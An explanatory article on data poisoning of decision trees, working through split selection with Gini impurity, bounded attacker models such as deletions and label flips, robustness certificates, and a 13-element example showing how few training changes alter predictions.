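# Data poisoning of decision trees under a bounded number of training-set changes

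## How a decision tree is learned, and where an attacker can interfere

A decision tree is a model that sorts items into classes by putting each item through a short series of tests. A bank might use one to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who will probably default, testing income first and then existing debt. A learning algorithm derives these tests from training data, which here consists of past loans with known outcomes. Anyone who can add or alter records in that data therefore has some influence on the tests, and through them on the predictions for later applicants. Data poisoning is the practice of deliberately changing the training data to change what the learned model predicts.

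The influence an attacker gains by changing a few training cases depends on how the algorithm uses them. The algorithm is simple enough to carry out by hand on a small example.

### Elements, splits and leaves

The past cases form the training set, and each case is an element. An element has features, the numbers or categories that describe the case (such as income, age, or the number of links in an email), and a label, the class of the case (such as repaid or defaulted, spam or legitimate).

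Each inner node of a tree learned from such elements holds a split, usually a test of whether one feature is at most some threshold. Items that pass the test go left and the rest go right, until they reach an end node, or leaf. The leaf predicts by majority vote, choosing the label that most of its training elements have. A new item, called the input, follows exactly one path from the top node, or root, to a leaf, and the sequence of splits along that path is its trace.

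*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) illustrates this with a dataset of 13 elements. Each element has a single numerical feature, x, and a label, white or black. The seven white elements are at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the six black ones are at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14. The elements up to 10 are therefore white except for those at 0 and 4, and all the elements above 10 are black. For now, the tree may have only one split, so its depth is 1.

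### How the algorithm chooses a split

CART and ID3, both from the 1980s, are the classic algorithms for learning decision trees. *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) treats them, ID3's successor C4.5, and nearly every other tree learner in practical use as variants of one procedure. This procedure scores the possible splits, keeps the best one, and repeats this on each of the two sides.

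The algorithm has only twelve distinct splits to consider. There are infinitely many thresholds between 0 and 14, but many divide the 13 elements in the same way. For example, x ≤ 4, x ≤ 5 and x ≤ 6 give the same split because no element lies at 5 or 6. A threshold of 14 is excluded because it would put every element on one side. With more features, the algorithm lists the splits for each feature and pools the lists.

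To score a split, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed the labels on each side are. CART uses Gini impurity. If p is the share of a class among the elements of a node, then

Gini impurity = sum over all classes of p(1 − p).

This is the probability that two elements, drawn at random from the node with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all labels agree, and with two classes it reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even mix. The score of a split weights the impurity of each side by the number of elements there:

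score = (size of left side × its impurity) + (size of right side × its impurity).

A lower score is better. Without the weighting, a split could score well just by putting one element alone on one side, which makes that side perfectly pure, and leaving the other side mixed.

The split x ≤ 10 sends nine elements to the left, seven white and two black, so the impurity there is 7/9 × 2/9 + 2/9 × 7/9 = 28/81, or about 0.35. The four elements on the right are all black and have impurity 0. The score is 9 × 28/81 + 4 × 0 ≈ 3.11. The split x ≤ 11 also sends the black element at 11 to the left, which then has seven white and three black elements and an impurity of 0.42. The right side stays pure, so the score is 10 × 0.42 = 4.2. Drews and colleagues report about 3.2 for this split, but their own definition gives 4.2. The ranking is the same either way. The same arithmetic for all twelve candidates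 gives the following scores.

| Split | Left: white / black | Right: white / black | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0 / 1 | 7 / 5 | 5.83 |
| x ≤ 1 | 1 / 1 | 6 / 5 | 6.45 |
| x ≤ 2 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 5 | 6.33 |
| x ≤ 3 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 5 | 5.94 |
| x ≤ 4 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 4 | 6.40 |
| x ≤ 7 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 6.10 |
| x ≤ 8 | 5 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 5.52 |
| x ≤ 9 | 6 / 2 | 1 / 4 | 4.60 |
| **x ≤ 10** | **7 / 2** | **0 / 4** | **3.11** |
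| x ≤ 11 | 7 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 4.20 |
| x ≤ 12 | 7 / 4 | 0 / 2 | 5.09 |
| x ≤ 13 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 | 5.83 |

Without a split, the 13 elements would have an impurity score of 6.46, so x ≤ 10 removes more than half of the impurity. The finished tree has a root with the test x ≤ 10 and two leaves. The left leaf predicts white because seven of its nine elements are white (a share of 0.78), and the right leaf predicts black because all four of its elements are black. The tree classifies an input of 5 as white and an input of 18 as black. It misclassifies two of its own training elements, the black ones at 0 and 4, because they fall in the left leaf, where most elements are white.

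The score depends only on the counts in the two middle columns, not on which white elements are on the left of a split or how far they are from the threshold. An attacker who wants a different split has to change these counts.

ID3 and C4.5 measure the mixture with entropy instead, the sum over classes of −p log₂ p, which is likewise 0 for a pure node and highest for an even mix. They then choose the split with the largest information gain: the entropy of the node before the split, minus the size-weighted average entropy of the two sides after it. On the 13 elements, x ≤ 10 has a gain of about 0.47 and x ≤ 11 a gain of about 0.32, so entropy leads to the same tree here. On other data the two measures can disagree about close calls. (Readers who go to the literature will also meet Gini impurity in other scalings. Blanc and colleagues write it as 4p(1 − p), twice the value above for two classes,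 and a constant factor of this sort has no effect on which split wins.)

### Growing the tree further, and when to stop

If a larger depth is allowed, the algorithm repeats the procedure on each side of the first split, using only the elements on that side. In the example, the right side is pure and needs no further splits. On the left, the best next split is x ≤ 0, which isolates the black element at 0 and lowers the score of that side from 3.11 to 1.75. Two more splits, at x ≤ 4 and then x ≤ 3, isolate the black element at 4. The tree now has five leaves, each with elements of only one colour, so it classifies all 13 training elements correctly.

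This is an improvement only if the element at 4 is labelled correctly. The deep tree predicts black for every input above 3 and up to 4 solely because of that element. If its label is wrong, the deep tree reproduces the error, whereas in the depth-1 tree the neighbours outvote it.

The algorithm stops at a node when all the labels there agree or when no candidate split would reduce the impurity. Practitioners usually add another limit, such as a maximum depth. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gives a worst-case running time on the order of d · n² · log n for n elements with d features, because the algorithm sorts the elements by every feature at each node, and the number of nodes can grow in proportion to n. In practice, most nodes hold far fewer than n elements and take much less time to process.

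This procedure is called greedy because it takes the split that looks best at the moment and never revises it, even where a slightly worse first split would have allowed a much better second one. Searching through all possible trees would avoid this problem but would take far too long on all but small datasets. Everything below a node depends on the split chosen there, so an attacker who changes the split at the root can rearrange the whole tree. Ties are a smaller problem. When two splits have exactly the same score, or a leaf holds as many white as black elements, the outcome depends on a convention in the software. Drews and colleagues treat any of the tied choices as possible.

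### Forests and boosting

Practitioners seldom rely on one tree when accuracy is the main concern. They combine many into an ensemble, and two methods dominate.

A random forest consists of decision trees trained independently. Each tree gets its own random sample of the training set and a random selection of the features, and the forest predicts by taking a vote among the trees or averaging their outputs. The algorithm usually draws as many elements as the training set has, with replacement, so some elements appear several times in a sample and others not at all. With 13 elements, a given tree's sample omits any particular element about 35% of the time. The trees therefore differ, and their errors partly cancel out in the vote. A misleading element likewise appears in only some of the trees' samples.

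Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose white counts as 1 and black as 0. A first tree with the split x ≤ 10 outputs 0.78 on the left and 0 on the right. On the left, its output is 0.22 too low for the white elements and 0.78 too high for the black ones at 0 and 4. The second tree is fitted to these errors instead of the labels. If it also has only one split, it splits at x ≤ 0, because that reduces the error most. The model's output is the sum of the outputs of all the trees. (This version uses squared error. For other measures of error, each tree fits the negative gradient, which is the direction in which a small change of the output would reduce the error fastest.) XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations. Unlike the trees in a forest, boosted trees depend on each other, so an element that distorts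 an early tree also changes the target of every later one.

Both methods work well on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, such as bank records, patient files and sensor logs. Neural networks have taken over work on images and text but have only partly replaced trees on tabular data, although people have expected them to do so for some years. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, conventional neural networks and TabPFN on 1,815 datasets. TabPFN is a foundation model for tables, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of the datasets, conventional networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. All models ran with standard settings, and the comparison covers only tables small enough for TabPFN, so it doesn't show how the three compare on larger ones. Trees did comparatively well on features with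 skewed distributions. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a split uses only the order of the values, so an extreme value has no more influence than a moderately high one.

Newer foundation models beat tree ensembles in some fields but not in others. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets, but in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost beat the same model on MIMIC and eICU, two collections of hospital records. Speed is a more durable argument for trees than accuracy. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) measured 1.2 milliseconds for a CatBoost prediction on one ordinary processor core, against 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor for the fastest foundation model in their test. The foundation model was more accurate, but it is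 too slow for a system that has to approve or block a card payment within two milliseconds. They propose training boosted trees to imitate the foundation model, so that a tree ensemble still makes the prediction.

### Who can reach the training data

A tree-learning algorithm takes its training set as given and cannot check the labels against another source. The organisation running it may not be able to check them either, because it often collects the data from strangers.

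Many spam filters, for example, learn from users who mark messages as spam or as legitimate. Calzavara and colleagues describe an attacker who opens a mailbox only to mark spam as legitimate. In another of their examples, an attacker gives low ratings to chosen products to mislead a recommender system. Crowdsourced labelling is also vulnerable, because a company pays strangers to label its images or texts, and a dishonest worker can enter the wrong class. In all these cases the attacker interferes mainly through the labels. An annotator, for instance, does not choose which items to label.

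Outsiders have more control over data in public repositories, since a contributor to an open dataset can supply whole elements, including their features. Drews and colleagues name online repositories and crowdsourcing as places where attackers can insert malicious elements, and they cite earlier work by Xiao and colleagues on adding such elements to a malware detector's training set. Malware detectors are hard to protect because they have to learn from real malicious files, and the attackers who write those files can design them to influence the detector's next version.

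These routes are plausible but largely undocumented. Neither Calzavara and colleagues nor Drews and colleagues report an actual attack on a deployed decision tree. Each route, such as a rogue mailbox or a dishonest annotator, affects only a few training elements among thousands, so researchers usually assume an attacker who can change no more than a fixed number of them.

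## What a bounded attacker may do to the training set

An attacker with a budget of n can change at most n training elements. The person who trains the tree does not know which elements were changed, or whether any were, and so has to consider every training set that at most n changes of a permitted kind can produce from the training set in hand, T. These training sets form the perturbed set, written Δ(T), which includes T itself because an attacker may do nothing.

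Pointwise robustness is a property of a single input. Let L be the learning algorithm, so that L(T) is the tree it learns from T, and L(T)(x) is the label this tree predicts for an input x. Drews and colleagues call x robust if

L(T')(x) = L(T)(x) for every T' in Δ(T).

The trees may differ in their splits, depth and predictions for other inputs, as long as the label of x stays the same. A single modified training set T' that leads to another label for x refutes robustness. If two splits or two labels tie, every way of breaking the tie must give x the same label.

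In the example with 13 elements, suppose that up to two may be missing. Whichever ones are missing, the best split still separates the elements up to 10 from those above 10. The left leaf then holds at least five white elements and at most two black ones, so every possible tree predicts white for an input of 5, and this input is robust for n = 2. Such a proof is called a certificate, and software can often find one by tracking ranges of label counts, without training each tree.

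### Four kinds of change

The perturbed set depends on what the attacker can do to an element. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) define three basic models, FAKE, MISS and FLIP, in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*. They treat malicious poisoning as one case of biased data, which also includes records shaped by past discrimination. Below, |A| is the number of elements in a set A, and A \ B is the set of elements in A but not in B.

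**Deletion:** FAKEₙ(T) = { T' ⊆ T : |T \ T'| ≤ n }

The FAKE model is named for the fake elements, up to n of them, that the training set T may contain. Removing them leaves T'. Drews and colleagues use this model.

**Insertion:** MISSₙ(T) = { T' ⊇ T : |T' \ T| ≤ n }

Here up to n elements are missing from the training set T, and T' is T with them restored. The restored elements may have any features and any label.

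**Label flips:** FLIPₙ(T) = { T' : |T'| = |T|, |T \ T'| ≤ n, and T' has the same feature values as T }

**Replacement:** { T' : |T'| = |T|, |T \ T'| ≤ n }

Replacement is like FLIP, except that the attacker may change a record's features as well as its label. An attacker who can edit records in a database can do this, since they can overwrite an applicant's income as easily as the outcome of the loan.

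Each model also has a version that allows changes only to elements with a certain property, such as records of women with a negative job evaluation. Meyer and colleagues call these versions "targeted". The term is unfortunate because it refers here to which training elements may change, while in the rest of the literature a targeted attack aims at particular inputs.

An analyst can also combine the models, for example when they suspect that up to n women received a wrong negative evaluation and that the records of up to m Black men are missing. The order of the changes matters because a label flip can affect an inserted element only if the insertion comes first. Meyer and colleagues prove that inserting, then flipping, then deleting gives the largest perturbed set, which contains every set that another order could produce, so they use this order throughout.

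A larger perturbed set is the cautious choice because a certificate for it also covers every subset. This helps when an attacker's powers don't exactly fit any of the models. For example, Severi and Meyer (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, study attackers who submit files to the crowdsourced threat feeds from which malware detectors learn. These attackers choose a file's features, but someone else assigns its label. Unrestricted insertion covers them, though it also covers attackers who could choose the label.

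### Looking back to the clean set, and forward to the poisoned one

The definition does not specify whether T is the training set before or after the attack. These two readings give different problems, but the literature often uses the same words for both.

Drews and colleagues, like Meyer and colleagues, start with a training set T that came from strangers and may already be poisoned. Δ(T) contains every clean set from which T could have come. If x is robust, the unknown clean set would have given the same prediction, so the attacker did not change the prediction for x. Calzavara and colleagues start with a clean set and ask which labels an attacker should flip to do the most harm. An organisation might ask the same question before it opens a trusted dataset to outside contributors.

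If the attacker only inserted elements, looking backward from T to the possible clean sets means deleting elements, and a set of 13 elements has only finitely many subsets. Looking forward to the sets such an attacker could produce means inserting elements, which gives infinitely many possibilities when a feature such as income can take infinitely many values. If the attacker removed elements, the backward direction also has infinitely many possibilities, because the clean set contained something that T does not.

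| What the attacker did | Backward, from the received set | Forward, from the clean set |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted up to n elements | Delete up to n: finite | Insert up to n: infinite |
| Deleted up to n elements | Insert up to n: infinite | Delete up to n: finite |
| Flipped up to n labels | Flip up to n: finite | Flip up to n: finite |
| Replaced up to n elements | Replace up to n: infinite | Replace up to n: infinite |

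The entries marked infinite assume that at least one feature has infinitely many possible values. These possibilities reduce to a finite number of cases, because a split's score depends only on the label counts on either side. Suppose an attacker adds one element to the 13. It can fall into one of 14 gaps (below 0, between two neighbouring values, or above 14) with either label, or it can share a value with an existing element that has the other label. That makes 28 + 13 = 41 arrangements. Within a gap, the exact value affects only the position of the threshold, if the software places thresholds midway between neighbouring values.

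A backward certificate shows only that the actual attack, if there was one, did not change the prediction. A different attack on the same clean set might still have succeeded. For label flips, the defender can rule this out by certifying a larger budget. Suppose the attacker flipped at most n labels of a clean set C to produce T. Any other attack on C with the same budget produces a set at most n flips from C, and therefore at most 2n flips from T. A certificate for 2n flips around T thus covers every attack on C with at most n flips, even though the defender has never seen C. For insertions, the same argument requires a combined model in which up to n elements are removed from T and up to n others are added.

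### Converting one budget into another

A replacement is one deletion plus one insertion, and a flip is a replacement that changes only the label. A certificate for n deletions combined with n insertions therefore also covers n replacements or n flips. A certificate for deletions alone covers neither, because deleting elements cannot change the features or labels of those that remain.

Flipping labels can change a leaf's majority in fewer steps than deleting or inserting elements. The left leaf of the example tree has seven white elements and two black ones, so white leads by five. If the split stays where it is, deleting a white element or inserting a black one reduces the lead by one, so an attacker needs five such changes for a tie. Flipping a white element to black reduces the lead by two, so three flips give black a majority of five to four.

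A budget of label flips can be converted into equal budgets of insertions and deletions. This is safe because the new budgets cover every flip, but they also cover many other changes, so fewer inputs can be certified. Meyer and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend. They could certify 71.5% of the test inputs against flips limited to 0.1% of the training set, but only about half against 0.1% insertions and 0.1% deletions. The flip model is better when the features are trustworthy and only the labels are in doubt.

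Authors state budgets either as a count or as a fraction of the training set. A count better reflects the effort an attack takes, since an attacker has to write each file or mark each message. It is also clearer for small datasets. Drews and colleagues use a split of the Iris flower dataset with 120 training elements, where a 1% budget allows only one change. A fraction is better for comparing datasets of different sizes, and for attackers whose influence grows with the data. Someone who runs 1% of the accounts on a platform will contribute roughly 1% of the reports, whether there are ten thousand or ten million. Theoretical work on how tree learning behaves as datasets grow generally uses fractions.

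### How many training sets there are

For deletions the count is simple. An attacker who inserted up to two of the 13 elements leaves the defender with one possibility if nothing is fake, 13 if one element is fake, and 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 if two are. That makes 92 training sets. In general, with |T| elements and a budget of n, the number is

C(|T|, 0) + C(|T|, 1) + … + C(|T|, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b elements out of a. (The general formula printed by Drews and colleagues starts at C(|T|, 1) and so leaves out T itself, but their figure of 92 includes it.)

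Training 92 small trees takes almost no time. But with 1,000 elements and n = 10, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ training sets, and training a tree on each would take more than eight billion years at a million trees per second. The largest example in Drews and colleagues uses 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, with a budget of 192, or about 1.5% of the images. There are about 10⁴³² possible training sets in that case.

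With two classes, label flips give the same counts as deletions, because choosing which labels to flip is the same as choosing which elements to delete. With 13 elements and up to two flips, there are again 92 training sets. The size of a perturbed set mainly determines whether anyone can check its training sets one by one. It is a poor guide to the danger, because a flip shifts the majority in a leaf by twice as much as a deletion but gives a perturbed set of the same size.

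### What the attacker wants and knows

Attackers with the same budget can have different goals. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguishes three. In an availability attack, the attacker wants the model to make so many errors that it becomes useless, no matter which inputs it gets wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify particular inputs and work normally otherwise. For example, a fraudster may want a bank to approve one loan application. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern to some training elements and gives them a chosen label, so that the model later assigns this label to any input with the same pattern.

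Availability attacks are the easiest to notice, because anyone who tests the model on trustworthy data will see the accuracy drop. The other two can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

Pointwise robustness certificates help against all three kinds of attack. A certificate for the loan application rules out a targeted attack on it. For an availability attack, the defender has to add up certificates. Suppose a tree classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly and certificates exist for 80 of these. Then every tree learned from a set in Δ(T) classifies at least those 80 correctly, so its accuracy on the test inputs is at least 80%. Backdoors are harder to certify against because a certificate for an ordinary email does not extend to the same email with the attacker's pattern added. The defender doesn't know the pattern and so cannot certify such inputs in advance, but they can check each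 email as it arrives. If a certificate exists for the email with the pattern included, then the clean training set would have led to the same label.

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings, while a black-box attacker lacks some or all of this knowledge. Black-box attackers may collect similar data, train a substitute model and design an attack against it, hoping that the attack also works on the real model. According to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoning works this way. Black-box attackers can also send inputs to the real model and learn from its outputs.

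A robustness certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, because the definition of robustness covers every T' in the perturbed set, including the one a perfectly informed attacker would choose. The assumption about the attacker's knowledge does matter when searching for attacks. Calzavara and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge to estimate the danger conservatively, and a less informed attacker with the same budget may do less damage.

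### Hard cases for the definition

A robust prediction can be wrong. The depth-1 tree predicts white for the black element at 4, and so do all 92 trees that result from removing up to two elements. If black is the correct class, the certificate shows that the tree would make the same error after any of these removals. An algorithm that always predicted white, whatever its training data, would be perfectly robust. Certificates are therefore useful only alongside a measurement of accuracy.

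Duplicates cause a more technical problem, because both Drews and colleagues and Meyer and colleagues define a training set as a mathematical set, in which an element is either present or absent. Real data often contain the same element several times. If a spammer marks fifty copies of a message as legitimate, the learning algorithm treats them as fifty elements, but a mathematical set contains only one. Merging duplicates can also rule out a flip. If there were also a black element at 7, flipping the white element at 7 would produce a second black one, the two would merge, and the requirement that T' be as large as T would exclude the flip. The remedy is to number every row of the data and apply the budget to rows. In random forests, one changed row counts as several changes for any tree whose sample repeats it.

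A budget that is small overall can be large within a subgroup. In a training set of 10,000 elements, 1% is 100 elements. If only 150 elements come from a minority, the attacker can use the whole budget there and alter two thirds of them. The perturbed set includes this case, so a certificate for a member of the minority remains valid, but fewer members may get one. On COMPAS, with flips limited to 0.4% of the training set (about 18 labels), Meyer and colleagues certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women and for no Black people, a gap that a single certification rate for the whole test set would hide. They attribute the gap to the data, in which the best split separates the two classes less cleanly for Black defendants. Weaknesses in their proof method could in principle explain it instead, but they also changed the data at random and found more actual reversals for Black people than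 for White people.

Finally, the attacker may exceed the budget. A certificate for n = 10 guarantees nothing about 11 changes, although the prediction may well stay the same. Since nobody knows the true number of changes, knowing the largest n for which a proof succeeds is more useful than knowing whether it succeeds for one fixed n. Drews and colleagues search for this limit by doubling n until no proof succeeds for any remaining input. The kind of change matters as much as the number, because a certificate for deletions does not apply if the attacker altered labels.

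### Which budgets are realistic

The papers on decision trees barely justify their budgets. Drews and colleagues mark 1% of the training set in their plots as a visual aid, and Meyer and colleagues test from 0.05% to 1%. Calzavara and colleagues go from 1% to 10% and describe 10% as an upper bound for realistic attacks, but they assume this bound rather than measure it.

Cinà and colleagues give a general reason for keeping budgets low. Poisoning is often possible because the data come from many people, as in crowdsourcing, which also means that one attacker will rarely control a substantial part of them. In a spam filter trained on 100,000 user reports, an attacker could reach 1% with 1,000 false reports, by sending fifty from each of twenty mailboxes. Reaching 10% would take 200 such mailboxes, which is possible but easier to detect.

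The best evidence on attackers' actual access to training data is a survey of 271 people working with AI in industry, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data were open to the public. An attacker may still be able to poison closed data if the organisation copied them from a public source, so Grosse and colleagues also asked what share of the training data came from public sources. About 30% of respondents used no public data, and another 20% used some but took less than a tenth of their training data from public sources. At most 11% took between 10% and 30% from public sources, yet 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in the survey paper's main comparison, which deal mostly with images, assume that the attacker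 alters a share in this range, and the other three assume a larger share.

These figures are an imperfect basis for choosing n. About a fifth of the respondents did not answer the question on public sources, and the survey covers AI systems in general. More importantly, the share of public data is only an upper limit on what an attacker could change through public sources. An attacker who can edit some entries of a public dataset does not control all of it, and the organisation may filter out some of what they insert. However, up to 30% of the respondents took more than 30% of their data from public sources, so a ceiling of 10% would be too low for some of them if a single attacker could reach most of that data.

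For most systems that learn from many independent contributors, a budget of 1% or less therefore seems more plausible than 10%. A 10% budget suits cases where one party, such as a labelling contractor, supplies a large part of the data. Malware detection may be another such case, since attackers can submit as many variants of a malicious file as they like. If a spam filter keeps old reports when it retrains, the budget also has to cover changes that accumulate over time. An attacker who mislabels five messages a day from one mailbox will have mislabelled 1,825 in a year.

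## How a few elements change the tree

A change to the training set can affect the prediction for an input in three ways. It can shift the majority vote in the input's leaf, move a threshold that lies close to the input, or make the algorithm choose a different split and relearn everything below it. The vote is the easiest of these to calculate, but a clear majority can be a badly misleading sign that a prediction is safe, even in the example with 13 elements.

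### Changing the vote in a leaf

Suppose the winning label in a leaf leads the runner-up by m elements. An attacker needs m deletions or m insertions to force a tie, and one more to reverse the vote. Flipping a label from the winner to the runner-up changes the margin by two, so m/2 flips force a tie if m is even, and (m + 1)/2 flips reverse the vote if m is odd.

For an input of 5 in the depth-1 tree, the vote is seven to two and m = 5. Deleting the white elements at 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 produces a tie, because the best split still separates the elements up to 10 from those above, and the left leaf now holds two elements of each colour.

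This calculation assumes that the split stays where it is. It also does not apply to a leaf whose elements all have the same label, such as the right leaf with its four black elements. A tie there would require deleting all four, and then the leaf would no longer exist.

### Moving a threshold

Many implementations place a threshold midway between two neighbouring training values. Drews and colleagues assume this for numerical features, as do the examples below, so the root of the example tree tests x ≤ 10.5.

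If an attacker deletes the white element at 10, the best split still separates white elements on the left from black ones on the right. But the elements nearest the split are now at 9 and 11, so the threshold moves to 10, and an input of 10.2 changes from white to black. Deleting the black element at 11 instead would move the threshold up to 11. An attacker who can insert elements has finer control over the threshold. Inserting a black element at 10.1 moves it to 10.05, and inserting a white one at 10.9 moves it to 10.95.

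One change is enough for this, however large the vote margin is, but it affects only inputs in the gap around the threshold. Few inputs lie in that gap where the data are dense, but the gap may be wide where they are sparse, for example among loan applicants with very high incomes. Deletions also create new possible thresholds. If the element at 4 is deleted, 3 and 7 become neighbours and the algorithm can split at 5. According to Drews and colleagues, up to n deletions from a training set T give roughly (n + 1) · |T| possible thresholds for a feature in the worst case.

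### Making another split win

With two classes, a side with w white and b black elements adds 2wb/(w + b) to the score of a split. An attacker can change which split is chosen by making another split purer, without changing most of the elements that determine the prediction in the input's leaf.

For an input of 5, the competing split that matters is the one between 3 and 4. Its score is initially much worse, at 5.94 against 3.11, because its right side mixes five black elements with the four white ones at 7, 8, 9 and 10. Deleting the four white elements makes that side entirely black.

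| Deleted elements | Score of the split just below 11 | Score of the split just below 4 | Prediction for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | **3.11** | 5.94 | white |
| 10 | **3.00** | 5.25 | white |
| 9, 10 | **2.86** | 4.36 | white |
| 8, 9, 10 | **2.67** | 3.17 | white |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2.40 | **1.50** | black |

After the fourth deletion, the root tests x ≤ 3.5. An input of 5 now goes right, into a leaf with five black elements and no white ones. Four deletions are enough for a unanimous vote for black, although the vote margin suggested that even a tie would take five. Three deletions are not enough, because all 378 training sets within three deletions of the original give white for an input of 5.

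The same four elements could also mislead a defender working backward from the observed tree. White has a comfortable majority in that tree, but if an attacker had inserted the elements at 7, 8, 9 and 10, a tree trained on the clean set would have classified 5 as black.

Which elements the attacker chooses matters as much as how many, because flipping labels can move the split as well as change the vote. Three flips would reverse the seven-to-two vote if the split stayed in place. Flipping the elements at 7, 8 and 9 to black does change the prediction for 5 to black, but it also moves the split to 3.5, and the vote in the new leaf is eight to one. Flipping 8, 9 and 10 leaves the prediction white, because the algorithm moves the threshold down to 7.5. This puts the three flipped elements on the other side, and the left leaf still has a white majority of four to two.

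A prediction can also be non-robust when every training element in its leaf has the same label. An input of 18 reaches the leaf with four black elements and no white ones. If three of them are deleted, the splits x ≤ 10.5 and x ≤ 0.5 have exactly the same score, 3.11. The second split sends 18 to a leaf with seven white elements and two black ones. Three deletions are therefore enough to make the prediction for 18 non-robust, because robustness requires every way of breaking a tie to give the same label.

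When the root changes, the algorithm must also relearn the levels below it. Suppose the maximum depth is 2 and the attacker again deletes 7, 8, 9 and 10. The new root tests x ≤ 3.5, and a second split at 0.5 isolates the black element at 0. This tree classifies all nine remaining elements correctly, whereas the original depth-2 tree gets the element at 4 wrong. A defender who looked only at training accuracy would prefer the tree learned from the altered data.

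### What a second split adds

On the original data, the depth-2 tree adds a split at 0.5 on the left side, with a score of 1.75, so it predicts black up to 0.5, white between 0.5 and 10.5, and black above 10.5.

Deleting the single element at 0 leaves the root unchanged but removes the reason for the second split. The best remaining split on the left is at 5.5, with a score of 1.5. It puts the white elements at 1, 2 and 3 and the black one at 4 in one leaf, and the white elements from 7 to 10 in the other. Both leaves predict white, so the prediction for an input of 0 changes from black to white.

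The tree still classifies an input of 5 as white after the deletion, but by a different rule. Before the deletion, the input fell between 0.5 and 10.5, a range with seven white elements and one black one. The rule that now applies covers inputs of at most 5.5, where there are three white elements and one black one. Checking only the prediction would not reveal that the margin has fallen from six to two.

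Deleting the white elements at 1 and 2 does more damage. The root again stays at 10.5. On its left side, a split at 5.5 now scores 1.33 and is chosen over the split at 0.5, which scores 1.67. The leaf for inputs up to 5.5 contains the elements at 0, 3 and 4, two of which are black, so an input of 5 is now classified as black. Two deletions were enough to cause this, although the original leaf had a margin of six. At depth 1, no three deletions could change the classification of this input.

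This last result depends on the midpoint rule. A learner that used the training value 4 itself as the threshold would send an input of 5 to the right, where all the elements are white. The prediction for an input of 4 would change to black under either rule.

### Why small nodes are easier to change

The score formula also gives a lower limit on the number of changes needed to replace a split. With two classes and Gini impurity, deleting an element never raises a split's score and lowers it by less than 2, so each deletion reduces the best split's lead over any rival by less than 2. If the lead is G, the attacker needs more than G/2 deletions to close it. A flip can raise one score and lower the other, each by less than 2, so the attacker needs more than G/4 flips.

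At the root of the example, the lead over the split just below 4 is 5.94 − 3.11 = 2.83. The formula gives a lower bound of two deletions to close this lead, and the true number is four. At the second split, the lead of x ≤ 0.5 over x ≤ 5.5 is 2.40 − 1.75 = 0.65, and a single deletion can close it.

These leads grow with the number of elements. If every element occurred 100 times, all scores and leads would be 100 times as large, and an attacker would need at least 142 deletions to replace the root by the split just below 4. Leads are usually smaller near the bottom of a tree, where nodes contain fewer elements. If each split divides its elements evenly, a training set of 10,000 leaves about ten elements in a node ten levels down. Changing one element can easily change the split at such a node but rarely changes the split at the root. Calzavara and colleagues use this difference to speed up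 their search for harmful label flips, since they usually have to retrain only a small subtree after each flip.

Altering a node deep in the tree takes few training-set changes, but it affects only inputs whose trace passes through that node. This is enough for an attacker who targets a particular input. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to alter many deep nodes or alter one near the root, which takes more training-set changes.

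The root can still be fragile when two features are almost equally good, as income and monthly salary might be, because their best splits may have nearly the same score even in a large dataset. Adding depth doesn't always make a prediction more fragile. In an example Drews and colleagues found in the Iris data, a depth-1 tree has a leaf divided evenly between two species, so one element is enough to change the prediction for every input that reaches that leaf. At depth 2, the algorithm can separate the two species with another split, and the predictions become more stable.

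### Stable trees and stable predictions

Researchers studied this sensitivity long before they treated it as a security problem, mostly because it affected people who read trees to learn from them. *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning* (Dwyer and Holte, 2007) quotes a 1995 account of engineers who used decision trees to find out why a manufacturing process had low yields. Different batches of data from the process gave radically different trees, and the engineers lost confidence in them even when the trees predicted well.

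Dwyer and Holte distinguish semantic stability, where similar training sets give trees with similar predictions, from structural stability, where they give trees that look alike. Semantic stability already had a measure, expected agreement, which is the probability that two trees assign the same class to a randomly chosen item. In *Improving Stability of Decision Trees*, Last, Maimon and Minkov trace this measure to Turney's 1995 work.

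Dwyer and Holte propose a measure of structural stability called region stability, the probability that a random item reaches equivalent leaves in both trees. Two leaves are equivalent if they predict the same class and the paths to them contain the same tests, in any order. For numerical features, thresholds within a chosen tolerance count as equal.

Agreement and region stability can differ widely, as they do for the depth-2 trees before and after the element at 0 is deleted. On the 13 original feature values, the trees disagree only at 0, so their agreement is 12/13, or 92%. But only the four values above 10 reach equivalent leaves, so region stability is 4/13, or 31%. Dwyer and Holte give another example, with two features. One tree tests x ≤ 5 first and y ≤ 3 second, and the other does the reverse. The trees agree on all four test items, but only two of the items reach equivalent leaves.

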